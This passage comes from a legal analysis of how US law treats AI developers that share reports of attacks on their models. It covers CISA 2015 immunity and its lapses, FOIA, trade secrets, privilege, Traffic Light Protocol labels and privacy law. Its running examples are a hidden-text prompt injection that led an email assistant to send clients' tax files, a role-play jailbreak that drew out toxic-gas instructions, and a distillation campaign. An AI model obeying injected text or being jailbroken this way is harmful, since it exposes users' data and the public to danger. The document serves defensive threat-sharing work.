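Section 106(b) covers "the sharing or receipt" of information, so it removes liability for sharing but not for the underlying failure. If the accounting firm sued over both the report and the stolen tax files, the court would dismiss only the claim about the report. An American statute also does not bind a court in Germany, where some of the firm's clients live.

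Immunity also covers only some of what a company does about an attack. Section 106(a) protects a company that monitors its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, which gives the developer some protection when it examines conversations to find the attack. Section 104(b) permits a company to operate defensive measures on its own systems, but section 106 does not bar lawsuits over those measures. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a brief for lawmakers, lists "implementing protective actions" among the activities the Act protects from liability, which is broader than the text of section 106.

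The gap matters most in the distillation case. A competitor that receives the developer's report is immune from suit for receiving it. But if it then blocks the reseller and cuts off several hundred ordinary customers, those customers can sue. The competitor would then have to rely on its own terms of service and the permission in section 104(b).

The Act creates no duty to share information, and no duty to warn anyone or act after receiving it. Under Section 108(i), the Act also exposes nobody to liability for choosing not to participate. If the competitor reads the toxic-gas report and doesn't fix its own model, an injured person cannot claim that the Act required a fix. But the Act leaves duties under other laws in place, so the injured person could still argue under ordinary negligence law that the competitor knew of the danger, and the report would be good evidence that it did. A company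 that joins a sharing group should therefore have someone read the reports it receives.

### Which recipients bring immunity

The table assumes that the report meets all the other conditions.

| Recipient | Does section 104(c) authorise sharing? | Does section 106(b) give immunity? |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor | Yes | Yes |
| An ISAC | Yes | Yes |
| The DHS channel | Yes | Yes |
| Another federal agency, contacted directly | Yes | Only for follow-up on an indicator the company has already shared through the DHS channel or with its regulator |
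| The company's own federal regulator | Yes | Yes, if the communication concerns a cybersecurity threat |
| A foreign government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute | No | No |

**Competitors and ISACs.** A company does not need to use a special channel to be protected when it shares information with another private company. The Frontier Model Forum is a private non-profit, so a developer that sends it a report has the same protection as one that sends the report to a competitor or an ISAC, whether or not the Forum calls itself an ISAC. DHS and DOJ say that if an ISAC later passes the information to DHS in a way that breaks the Act's rules, only the ISAC loses its protection, and the company that shared the information keeps its immunity.

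A company can use **the DHS channel** by joining the automated feed, filling in a form on CISA's website or emailing CISA. DHS and DOJ treat all three as part of the channel. The automated feed uses standard fields that suit IP addresses and file fingerprints, but an email is probably better for describing a role-play attack that runs over several evenings. CISA does not reveal the sender's identity to other participants in the feed unless the sender agrees.

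**Other federal agencies.** The restriction comes from section 106(b)(2), which requires a company that shares with the federal government to do so consistently with section 105(c)(1)(B). As codified, that provision makes the DHS process the government's way of receiving indicators by email, web form or automated feed, with two exceptions. One covers communications about an indicator the company has "previously shared", if they describe the threat or help to develop a defensive measure.

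The order in which a company contacts agencies therefore matters. If the developer emails the hidden text to CISA and then discusses it with the FBI, it can be immune from lawsuits over both disclosures. If it goes to the FBI first, it is not immune for that disclosure, even if the FBI immediately forwards the information to DHS. DHS and DOJ play down the risk, saying that reports to law enforcement generally do not raise liability issues, particularly when they concern an actual or attempted crime. This is more reassuring for the stolen tax files than for the toxic-gas jailbreak, where it is unclear that anyone committed a crime.

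The guidance lists only the DHS channel and the two exceptions as routes to immunity for sharing with the government. A company might still argue that a telephone call to the FBI is immune, because section 105(c)(1)(B) mentions only electronic methods and the call is therefore consistent with it.

The same problem affects reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A developer could send each indicator to CISA first and keep its later conversation with the Center tied to that indicator. The President could also solve the problem without new legislation by using section 105(c)(2)(B) to designate another federal body to run a second receiving process under the same rules, including immunity. The Act makes the Department of Commerce, which contains the Center, eligible for this role and excludes the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency. The President would have to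 give Congress at least 30 days' notice and certify that the designation is necessary.

**Regulators.** The other exception covers a regulated company's communications with its federal regulator "regarding a cybersecurity threat". A bank that uses the developer's assistant can report a prompt injection to its banking regulator and remain immune. The identity of the developer's own regulator is less clear. The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer-protection law against most American companies, but a court might doubt that this makes them all "regulated" entities.

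This exception is also narrower than the definition of an indicator because it uses the word "threat". A communication about a red team's finding, for example, may not concern a cybersecurity threat. For the same reason, the exclusions for protected speech and breaches of consumer terms could defeat immunity for a report to a regulator.

The Act's definitions of "non-Federal entity" and "private entity" exclude any foreign power. The Act takes that term from a surveillance statute, which defines it to include "a foreign government or any component thereof". The UK AI Security Institute is part of a British government department, so it is neither a non-federal entity nor a US agency, and section 104(c) does not authorise sharing with it. A developer may still send it a report if other laws and the developer's contracts allow, but the Act's protections would not apply.

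CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Participant Protections* seems to offer broader protection, since it lists "international partners" among the non-federal entities whose sharing can receive liability protection. This is consistent with the statute if the term means foreign companies, which the definitions exclude only if a foreign government controls them. If it means foreign governments, the statute prevails. A developer that wants the Institute to see a report can send it to CISA to pass on to its international partners, so that the developer itself shares only through the protected channel.

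### Expiry and revival

These protections depend on the Act being in force. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. A stopgap spending law revived it in November, more than six weeks later. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, and the annual spending act restored it on February 3 and extended it to September 30, 2026.

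Congress extended the Act before that deadline. The House passed another stopgap funding bill on September 1 by 370 votes to 48 (Santaliz, 2026, *House clears government shutdown threat before midterms*). The bill moved the Act's expiry to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

When the Act lapses, the laws that section 104(c) had overridden apply again, though sharing does not itself become illegal. Under the sunset clause, section 111(b) in the U.S. Code, the Act's provisions "continue in effect" for any authorised action taken before the expiry date and any information obtained through such an action. If the developer emails CISA on the last day before a lapse, it remains immune for that email however long the lapse lasts, but it has no immunity for an identical email sent the next morning.

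It is harder to tell whether the Act covers information received before a lapse but forwarded during it. Suppose an ISAC receives the hidden text on December 10 and forwards it to its members on December 14, after a lapse has begun. The ISAC could argue that because it obtained the text through an authorised action, the Act still governs everything it does with that text, including sharing it further. A plaintiff would reply that forwarding is a new act of sharing, as DHS and DOJ treat it, and that nothing authorised it at the time.

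The developer could extend the ISAC's argument by noting that monitoring its own systems is also an authorised action, so anything it discovered before the lapse might remain shareable afterwards. A court would probably hesitate to accept that, because the expiry date would then have little effect on information companies already hold. A cautious ISAC would wait or rely on its members' contracts.

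If the Act lapses and is later revived, whether it protects reports sent during the lapse depends on the wording of the law that revives it. If Congress only changes the end date in section 111, the Act reads as though it had never lapsed, which favours the company. But the Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that courts should not apply a new statute to past conduct in a way that impairs existing rights unless Congress clearly intended it. Someone who acquired a claim during the lapse would argue that Congress had not clearly taken it away. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill during the 2025 shutdown that would have settled the question by making the liability protections retroactive.

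### Did companies stop sharing?

Before the first lapse, supporters of renewal warned that sharing could fall by 80 to 90 percent. The available evidence is thin, but it does not show a drop that large. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more.

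Daniel's remark is one informed person's impression, not a count, and members of an established alliance are probably among the last to stop sharing data. It also describes a year in which the Act was in force most of the time. Companies could reasonably expect Congress to revive it after each lapse, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if it ended for good. The forecast may still prove right if the Act expires permanently, but it looks much too high for a lapse of a few weeks.

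Participation in the DHS automated feed fell earlier, while the Act was fully in force, so legal protection was evidently not enough to keep participants. The feed is also a poor measure of private sharing because it mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

Daniel's point about new organizations is the most relevant to AI. Banks have exchanged threat data for decades and have established contracts and habits for doing so. AI developers signed their first joint agreement in 2025, and the proposed AI-ISAC does not yet exist. If uncertainty mainly deters newcomers, it would reduce sharing about attacks on AI models more than the experience of older groups suggests.

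### The dispute over renewal

Members of both parties support a long-term renewal, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for one. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul told Roll Call that he would support a long-term renewal if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His example was sending the FBI to threaten Twitter or Facebook. His complaint grew out of CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election were moderated.

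Peters accuses Paul of confusing the 2015 Act with CISA, the agency that shares its initials. CISA runs the DHS channel, so a senator who distrusts the agency might reasonably want limits on it before renewing its role. But the conduct Paul describes does not depend on the Act. Officials who pressure a social media company over a post are not receiving a cyber threat indicator, and letting the Act expire would not stop them. The Act also limits federal use of shared information to listed purposes, such as cybersecurity and preventing serious harm, which do not include policing lawful opinion. Paul's amendment may have merit as a free-speech measure, but it is tied to the Act mostly because the Act needs renewing and he chairs the committee.

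Industry wants the protections extended until 2035. A coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress for an extension in November, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*. Starks (2026) explained in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that they want the renewal included in the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, added to the pressure with a report on AI and cybersecurity. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that experts cited in the report want a long-term renewal, and criticizes the report for not mentioning the lapses or the December deadline.

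The best argument for a long renewal is that sharing programmes take time to build. A company has to negotiate agreements, connect its systems and train staff to remove personal data, and that expense is hard to justify for a protection that may expire in ten weeks. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about certainty, but notes that a shorter extension would let Congress see how the Act works alongside newer rules, such as those on mandatory incident reporting.

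A long renewal without changes would leave AI developers until 2035 with definitions that don't make clear whether jailbreaks and distillation are covered, and Congress would have less reason to revisit them. Daniel favours a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give lawmakers time to update it for AI. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that the statute would "absolutely" benefit from definitions related to distillation attacks.

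Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the Act through fiscal year 2035, one of them without changes. The House bill that would add AI to the text also runs to 2035, but by October it had not reached the House floor. Daniel's approach seems the most sensible for AI if Congress uses the extra time, though Congress's record since September 2025 is not encouraging.

On December 8, House appropriators from both parties introduced another stopgap bill, which would extend the Act and government funding to March 19, 2027, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill*. House leaders planned to vote the next day under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). The Senate was preparing a much larger package combining government funding with the defence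 bill and a farm bill. By the evening of December 8, neither chamber had passed an extension beyond December 11.

Renewing the Act should become politically easier in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire to succeed Paul as committee chair. Hassan co-sponsored Peters's bill to renew the Act for ten years without changes.

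## Keeping shared reports secret

A developer that is immune from suit for sharing a report can still lose control of its contents. An agency may have to release its copy to a journalist, and a competitor may forward the report to someone the developer would not have chosen. The developer can also lose rights that depend on secrecy, such as trade-secret protection and legal privilege, even if no one leaks the report. No recipient is safest in every respect. Federal public-records law does not apply to a competitor's copy, but the 2015 Act preserves privilege only for reports shared with the federal government.

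### Public-records requests

Foreign companies can request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and requesters don't have to give a reason. The AI company suspected in the distillation case could therefore ask CISA for the report containing the accusation against it.

Section 105(d)(3) of the 2015 Act is the developer's best protection against such a request. It exempts from disclosure any cyber threat indicator or defensive measure that a company shares with the federal government under the Act. Agencies must withhold the information "without discretion". The section also overrides state and local disclosure laws, and section 104(d)(4) gives similar protection to indicators that a company sends directly to a state or local government. The information does not have to be secret, so a jailbreak already posted online can qualify.

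The exemption from disclosure is easier to get than immunity from suit. It covers anything shared "under" the Act, and section 104(c) authorises sharing with any federal agency. A developer that sends an indicator directly to the FBI or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation may lose its immunity but keeps the exemption. If the Act lapses, section 111(b) preserves the exemption for reports the agency already holds.

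Section 108(n) has an exception for criminal cases. If prosecutors charged the person who sent the invoice, and the law required them to show the defence their evidence, the exemption would not stop them from handing over the developer's report.

Some agencies require a company that privately contacts officials about a pending decision to put the contact on the public record. Section 105(d)(4) exempts a company from those rules when it provides an indicator or a defensive measure, so a developer with an application before an agency can still privately warn the agency about an attack.

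All of this depends on the report meeting the Act's definitions, which is doubtful for the toxic-gas jailbreak and much of the distillation report. For anything outside those definitions, the main protection is FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made the exemption easier to use. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps, and the lower courts ordered disclosure because it would not cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy.

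The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. A developer should therefore ask for one in writing before sending anything, and mark the report as confidential. A 1987 executive order normally requires an agency to notify a company before releasing information marked confidential, which gives the company time to object or sue.

Exemption 4 is still weaker than section 105(d)(3). The developer has to show that the information is commercial, which should be easy for a description of weaknesses in a product it sells. Since 2016, FOIA has also required an agency that withholds information to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, and courts disagree about what kind of harm counts under Exemption 4. The obvious harm from publishing the role-play is that somebody might make the gas. That endangers the public more than the developer's business, so it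 would help for the developer to explain the commercial harm too. If the role-play is already on social media, it is no longer confidential, and Exemption 4 does not protect it.

Section 105(d)(2) lets a company designate an indicator or a defensive measure as its own commercial, financial and proprietary information. The designation covers only information that section 105(d)(3) already protects, so using it to invoke Exemption 4 seems to add little protection.

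The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 provides another exemption, which does not expire. It covers information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily submits to DHS with an express statement that it expects protection under the Act. The exemption also covers the submitter's identity. An official who knowingly discloses protected information without authority can go to prison for up to a year. But the information must not be customarily in the public domain, and it must relate to systems so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, the economy or public health, or to services that such systems depend on.

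An accounting firm's email assistant is not vital in that sense. If the developer sells the same assistant to hospitals or electricity companies, it could submit the prompt-injection report by arguing that the weakness threatens them too. That argument is harder to make for the jailbreak report, because a recipe for poison gas endangers people without exposing a weakness in any hospital or power station. It is also harder to make for a report on distillation, because distillation copies a model without stopping it from working.

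In the prompt-injection case, section 105(d)(3) protects the hidden text and the attacker's web address. If the developer also sends the log with 212 clients' names, it has to rely on Exemption 4 and a separate exemption for personal privacy. The privacy exemption would probably protect the Texas subscriber's email address and his remarks about his divorce, though leaving them out is simpler.

### Trade secrets

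The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a trade secret only while its owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and the information is valuable because others who could profit from it do not know it. Nearly every state has a similar law. The measures do not have to be perfect, and courts usually look at ordinary precautions such as restricting access, marking documents and making people sign confidentiality agreements.

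A trade secret can stay protected after it is shared, but this depends largely on the recipient's obligations. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential loses the property right. If the developer emails its method of detecting distillation to a competitor without a confidentiality agreement, it could lose that protection even if the competitor tells nobody.

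Sharing a secret method with a group is much safer if every member has signed a confidentiality agreement. But if the developer later sued someone for stealing the method, the defendant's lawyers would still ask how many engineers at how many companies had seen it, whether anyone enforced the agreement, and when the duty of confidentiality ended. Some courts have held that a secret loses its legal protection when the confidentiality agreement expires, so a three-year agreement is a poor fit for a method the developer expects to use for ten years.

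The 2015 Act helps most when the recipient is the federal government. Under section 105(d)(1), giving the government an indicator or a defensive measure does not waive trade-secret protection. Under section 108(g)(2), as codified in the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act abrogates trade-secret rights, whoever the recipient is. This does not protect a developer that tells a competitor its secret, because the developer loses the right through its own disclosure rather than through the Act.

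Section 104(c)(2) may be more useful to a developer that shares with a competitor. According to the U.S. Code, a company that receives an indicator or a defensive measure "shall comply" with lawful restrictions the sender places on its use or further sharing. A developer that attaches a clear restriction can argue that the competitor had a statutory duty to keep the information confidential, even without a signed agreement. The argument seems sound, but unlike a signed agreement, it depends on the information qualifying under the Act.

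Even if the detection method legally remains a trade secret, it may lose much of its commercial value. Once the developer's main rivals know how it detects distillation, the developer can still sue anyone who leaks the method, but the method no longer gives it an advantage over those rivals. The developer could share only what the method found, such as the 3,000 accounts and their traffic patterns. But the operators will probably abandon those accounts within days, while the method could help other developers catch the next campaign. Trade-secret law therefore gives the developer a reason to withhold the part of the report that would stay useful longest.

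The other two reports contain fewer secrets. The Texas subscriber wrote the role-play and can publish it, so the developer cannot treat it as its own trade secret. The developer's description of the retraining might be one. In the prompt-injection case, every user can see that the assistant now asks before it sends files to an unfamiliar address, so that change is not secret, but the code that decides which addresses are unfamiliar could be.

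### Legal privilege

A company usually loses attorney–client privilege over a communication by showing it to an outsider. The work-product doctrine also protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare in anticipation of litigation. A company usually loses that protection only if it gives the material to an opponent or makes it much easier for an opponent to get.

Most federal appeals courts do not let a company show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. Under section 105(d)(1), however, a company that gives the federal government cyber threat indicators or defensive measures under the Act does not waive "any applicable privilege or protection". If the lawyers' analysis in the prompt-injection case describes how the hidden text defeated the assistant's controls, the developer can send that description to CISA and still claim privilege against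 the accounting firm.

The lawyers' opinion on who was at fault is not an indicator, so the ordinary waiver rule applies to it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a company that intentionally waives privilege by giving a document to a federal agency may also have to produce other privileged documents on the same subject, if a court finds that in fairness they should be considered together.

Under the Act, sharing a report with the federal government does not waive privilege, but there is no such rule for sharing with a competitor or an ISAC. Courts usually treat an omission like this as deliberate. Permission to share under section 104(c) does not necessarily preserve privilege, although a developer might argue that the section's phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" overrides the law of waiver. It is safer for a company to assume that it loses attorney–client privilege over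 anything it sends to a competitor. Work-product protection is more likely to survive, because the competitor is not the developer's opponent in the accounting firm's lawsuit and may have promised confidentiality.

The common-interest doctrine allows parties with the same legal interest to exchange privileged material without waiving privilege. Two developers preparing to sue the same distiller could probably use it. It is unlikely to cover two developers that only want to fix the same jailbreak, because courts generally require a shared legal interest, not just a commercial or technical one. Some courts also require litigation to be pending or expected.

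Section 105(d)(1) preserves only an existing privilege, and an investigator's report may never have been privileged. In 2019, the bank Capital One discovered that an intruder had taken data on about 100 million Americans. Its outside lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and report to them. When customers sued, the bank said the report was work product.

In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for the same kind of work. After the breach, it signed a new agreement that kept the services and payment terms but put lawyers in charge. The bank first paid from an existing retainer that it had classed as a business expense, and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and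 its accountant. The magistrate judge concluded that Capital One had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation.

The ruling depended on why the report was written, and its wide circulation was evidence that the bank had wanted it for business reasons. Similarly, if the developer's lawyers commission an analysis of an attack and the developer then sends it to a dozen companies so they can fix their assistants, the accounting firm can argue that the analysis was an engineering document from the start.

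Target had more success after its own data breach, when one team investigated for ordinary business purposes and a separate team worked for the company's lawyers. In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the second team's material. An AI developer can copy this arrangement by having engineers write the attack report from the assistant's logs, without using the lawyers' analysis. Privilege protects communications and not the underlying facts, so the engineers can describe the hidden text and the fix without revealing legal advice. A small developer may not be able to afford two investigations.

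### Contracts and handling labels

The conflict between the developer's immunity and its promise to keep the accounting firm's data confidential is harder to resolve if their contract sends disputes to a private arbitrator, as many business contracts do. Section 106(b) bars a claim "in any court", and the firm could argue that an arbitrator is not a court. The developer would reply that if no court can hear a claim, the claim does not exist in arbitration either. I think the developer has the better argument, but if the arbitrator wrongly rejects it, the developer may be stuck with the decision, because courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision for a mistake about the law.

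An exception for security reports would avoid the dispute. Confidentiality clauses commonly allow only disclosures that the law requires, so they don't permit voluntary attack reports. The exception should list competitors and sharing groups among the permitted recipients and require the developer to remove the customer's name. If it covered only sharing "under the 2015 Act", it might exclude jailbreaks and would be of little use while the Act was lapsed.

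Section 108(g)(1), which preserves contracts, can also help the developer, because it covers the agreements that members of a sharing group sign with each other. A member that leaks the developer's report in breach of such an agreement has probably also broken a lawful restriction. If so, the member did not share the report in accordance with the Act, so it has no immunity and the developer can sue.

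Security teams often set such restrictions with the Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, maintains. The current version, from 2022, has five labels:

| Label | How far a recipient may pass the information on | Possible use in the sample reports |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | No further than the individuals who received it | The name of the company suspected of distillation |
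| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Within the recipient's own organization, to those who need to know | The role-play that still works on a competitor's model |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organization's clients who need to know | The attacker's web address, so that business customers can block it |
| TLP:GREEN | Within the security community, but not publicly | The hidden-text technique, once developers have fixed it |
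| TLP:CLEAR | To anyone | Advice to make assistants ask before they send files |

WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) is labeled TLP:CLEAR, so its readers may repost it freely. A developer can label parts of a report separately. This is better than marking the whole report TLP:RED, which would leave the recipient's engineers unable to act on it.

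A Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label is not binding by itself. A membership agreement can make it binding, and section 104(c)(2) of the Act probably does so for indicators and defensive measures, but only for non-federal recipients. CISA follows the labels as a matter of policy. The Act requires DHS to pass indicators from its automated process to the other designated federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, and to pass on those it receives in other ways as quickly as practicable. A developer therefore cannot count on TLP:RED to keep an indicator inside CISA. Under the protocol's own rules, the labels also have no effect on freedom-of-information laws.

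### Closed meetings with government

Information that companies share in meetings can also become public. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires a group that gives a federal agency collective advice to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. The Act does not apply when one developer briefs CISA alone. But if several developers want to agree on a recommendation to the government, such as a common way to report distillation, and must describe live attacks to explain their reasons, the Act could make those details public.

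For almost 20 years, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) solved this problem for industries such as energy and banking. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS)'s *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) cites section 451(a) of title 6, which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt advisory committees from the open-meetings law. The charter CISA (2023) published also covered ad hoc groups that met to give consensus advice. DHS ended the council in a notice dated March 12, 2025, according to CISA's archived *CIPAC Frequently Asked Questions*.

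DHS established the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) on July 1, 2026, to replace CIPAC. The official notice, which CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes, exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter". Successive Secretaries had also exempted CIPAC, according to a DHS notice on the federal eRulemaking Program, although the CyberScoop article presents the exemption as a key difference between the two.

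The practical differences between CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI concern how private the meetings are and what records are kept. Before the launch, an official told CyberScoop that CIPAC discussions had been "closed by default", and that DHS would have more freedom under the new system to open some meetings or release transcripts. AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* describes the councils' discussions as private, but if a developer discussed distillation by a named company, a published transcript would reveal much of what the developer wanted to keep quiet. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that the official notice omits the meeting and recordkeeping rules in CIPAC's charter, and expects them to appear in later bylaws.

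ANCHOR-CI may suit AI developers better than its predecessor, CIPAC. CIPAC organized its councils by 16 sectors, and a company that sells the same model to banks, hospitals and water utilities does not fit neatly into any of them. ANCHOR-CI adds councils for particular industries and for threats that cross sectors. But CISA decides who joins, so developers cannot form a council on their own.

Industry's main complaint is about liability. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that CIPAC gave participants liability protection, which let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure, and that the new notice omits it. The loss is probably smaller than that account suggests. Section 451 lets the Secretary waive the open-meetings law but not bar lawsuits or suspend antitrust law, and an agency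 cannot grant such immunity in a charter. Statutes such as the 2015 Act still protect indicators that companies share in a meeting. Executives may still speak less freely if they believe they have lost legal protection.

As a former CISA employee points out in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, exempting a meeting from the open-meetings law does not exempt its records from FOIA, though people often assume that it does. Slides that a developer leaves with CISA are agency records, and so are an official's notes on what the developer's engineers said. Section 105(d)(3) would protect the indicators in them, but a remark that the developer had known about the weakness for two months would need another exemption to be withheld. Until CISA publishes the bylaws, a developer should ask before each meeting who will keep notes or a transcript.

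## Users' personal data and private messages in attack reports

A report on an attack against a model often reveals more about people's private lives than a list of hostile IP addresses does, because the evidence is something a person wrote. The Texas subscriber's role-play appears alongside remarks about his divorce and medication, and the prompt-injection report names 212 clients who may never have heard of the developer.

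Privacy rules can limit the sharing of attack data even within a single company. In *BinaryShield*, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), who work at Microsoft, explain that companies like theirs run several AI services under separate privacy rules. If a business assistant detects a prompt injection, those rules can stop the company from passing the raw prompt to the team behind its consumer chatbot, and the chatbot may stay exposed for months.

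The 2015 Act overrides American privacy laws for the reports it covers, so those laws matter most when the Act has lapsed or may not cover a report, such as one about the toxic-gas jailbreak.

### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that carry or store people's messages may disclose them. Section 2702 in the U.S. Code, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, forbids anyone who provides an "electronic communication service" to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of a communication in electronic storage. A similar ban applies to a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for customers. People can sue over an unlawful disclosure for at least $1,000 each, though some courts first require proof of actual loss.

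The law is unsettled on whether a chat with an AI model falls under the Act. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision directly on point but says the Act may well apply. A chatbot transmits prompts and replies, as an email service does, and stores the chat history, as a storage service does. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel of lawyers who agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of service.

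Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, is more confident because courts have treated what people send to websites as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though a computer receives them. Pfefferkorn also points to a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data in which a Homeland Security agent cited the Act, but concedes that the agent may have copied the citation from a template.

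The comparison with websites can also help the developer. Under the Act, the "addressee or intended recipient" of a communication can consent to its disclosure. In *In re Facebook Privacy Litigation* (2011), a federal court in California reasoned that if users' clicks on advertisements were messages to Facebook, then Facebook was the recipient and could consent to their disclosure. A developer could make the same argument about prompts. The subscriber would reply that he was using a tool, not writing to the company.

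Another argument is that the ban on disclosure by remote computing services applies only if the provider has no authority to access the contents for services other than storage and processing, so it may not cover the many developers that train models on consumers' chats. California courts first considered this argument in *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), which arose from a murder prosecution. The Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fall outside the Act because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business. The California Supreme Court took up the case, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged it to hold the opposite, according to the Chamber's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025). The Court of Appeal's opinion therefore does not settle the question, and it never bound the federal courts.

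If the Court of Appeal was right, a developer that trains on its subscribers' chats is freer to share them than one that promises never to look at them. Business contracts commonly forbid training on customers' data, so the accounting firm's data would have more protection than the Texas subscriber's.

### When a provider may disclose messages

The Stored Communications Act is stricter about the contents of messages than about account records. A provider may give records such as names, IP addresses and payment details to anyone except a government body. Under this Act, the developer can therefore send the distillation campaign's account data to a competitor more easily than to CISA. The sample questions are message contents, so the developer needs an exception to share them with anyone.

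**Consent** is the most useful exception. The accounting firm received the invoice, so it can agree to let the developer share it. The Texas subscriber is unlikely to agree, so the developer would have to rely on its terms of service. OpenAI argued similarly in July that a ChatGPT user had consented to the alleged disclosure of her prompts by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action over outside companies that allegedly read users' conversations. Neither article mentions an attack report, but both lawsuits show users will sue over who sees their chats. A developer would be safer with terms that expressly mention sharing attacks with other developers than with a general clause about "partners".

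**Protecting the provider's rights or property** is another exception, but the disclosure must be "necessarily incident" to that protection. The exception fits the distillation report, because showing sample questions to a reseller or cloud provider may help stop the campaign. It is a poor fit for the jailbreak report, because the developer has already closed the account and retrained its model, and the warning mainly protects a competitor. The developer could argue that competitors will send warnings in return, but a disclosure made for such an indirect benefit is hard to call necessary.

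**Emergencies** allow disclosure only to a government body, and only if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. If the subscriber wrote that he would release the gas on Friday, the developer could tell the FBI, but curiosity about poison would not be enough. The developer could not use this exception to send his conversation to a competitor or to the UK AI Security Institute, because only American bodies count as governmental under the Act.

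State privacy laws may also apply. The Texas statute, like many others, has an exception for responding to security incidents and malicious activity. The Federal Trade Commission can separately take action against a company that breaks its privacy promises.

### The duty to remove personal information

A company that relies on the 2015 Act must still remove information from its reports if the information is "not directly related to a cybersecurity threat" and the company knows, at the time of sharing, that it is about or identifies a specific individual. This requirement is in section 104(d)(2), part of the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*.

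The duty to remove personal information depends on what the company knows. If a reviewer honestly mistakes a client's surname for a folder name, leaving it in does not breach the duty. But DHS and DOJ warn that a company loses immunity and the Act's other protections if it fails to remove information it knows is personal and unrelated to the threat. They advise particular care with messages written by users, which are more likely to contain sensitive details. The duty does not expressly cover defensive measures, but the two departments recommend reviewing those the same way.

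A jailbreak report can qualify as an indicator under the Act because it describes a vulnerability, even if there was no cybersecurity threat. Read literally, the Act then requires the developer to remove everything it knows to be personal information, including the attacker's account name, because there is no threat to which that information could directly relate.

Checking long conversations by hand is slow. In a survey for *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), 14 of 18 security practitioners said AI could help find and remove private information before sharing, but 12 worried that AI tools without enough controls might break privacy rules. Under the Act, a company that uses a tool instead of a manual review must configure it to remove the information, but the tool doesn't have to catch everything. If an employee notices a name that the tool missed, however, the company knows about it and should delete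 it.

### Redacting the prompt-injection report

The table works through the developer's draft, with a few invented details to show the harder choices.

| Line in the draft | What to do | What the recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's email address | May stay, because recipients can block it | Nothing |
| The employee's name and email address | Must go; write "an employee who handles invoices" | The chance to warn that employee |
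| The request to summarise the day's mail | May stay | Nothing |
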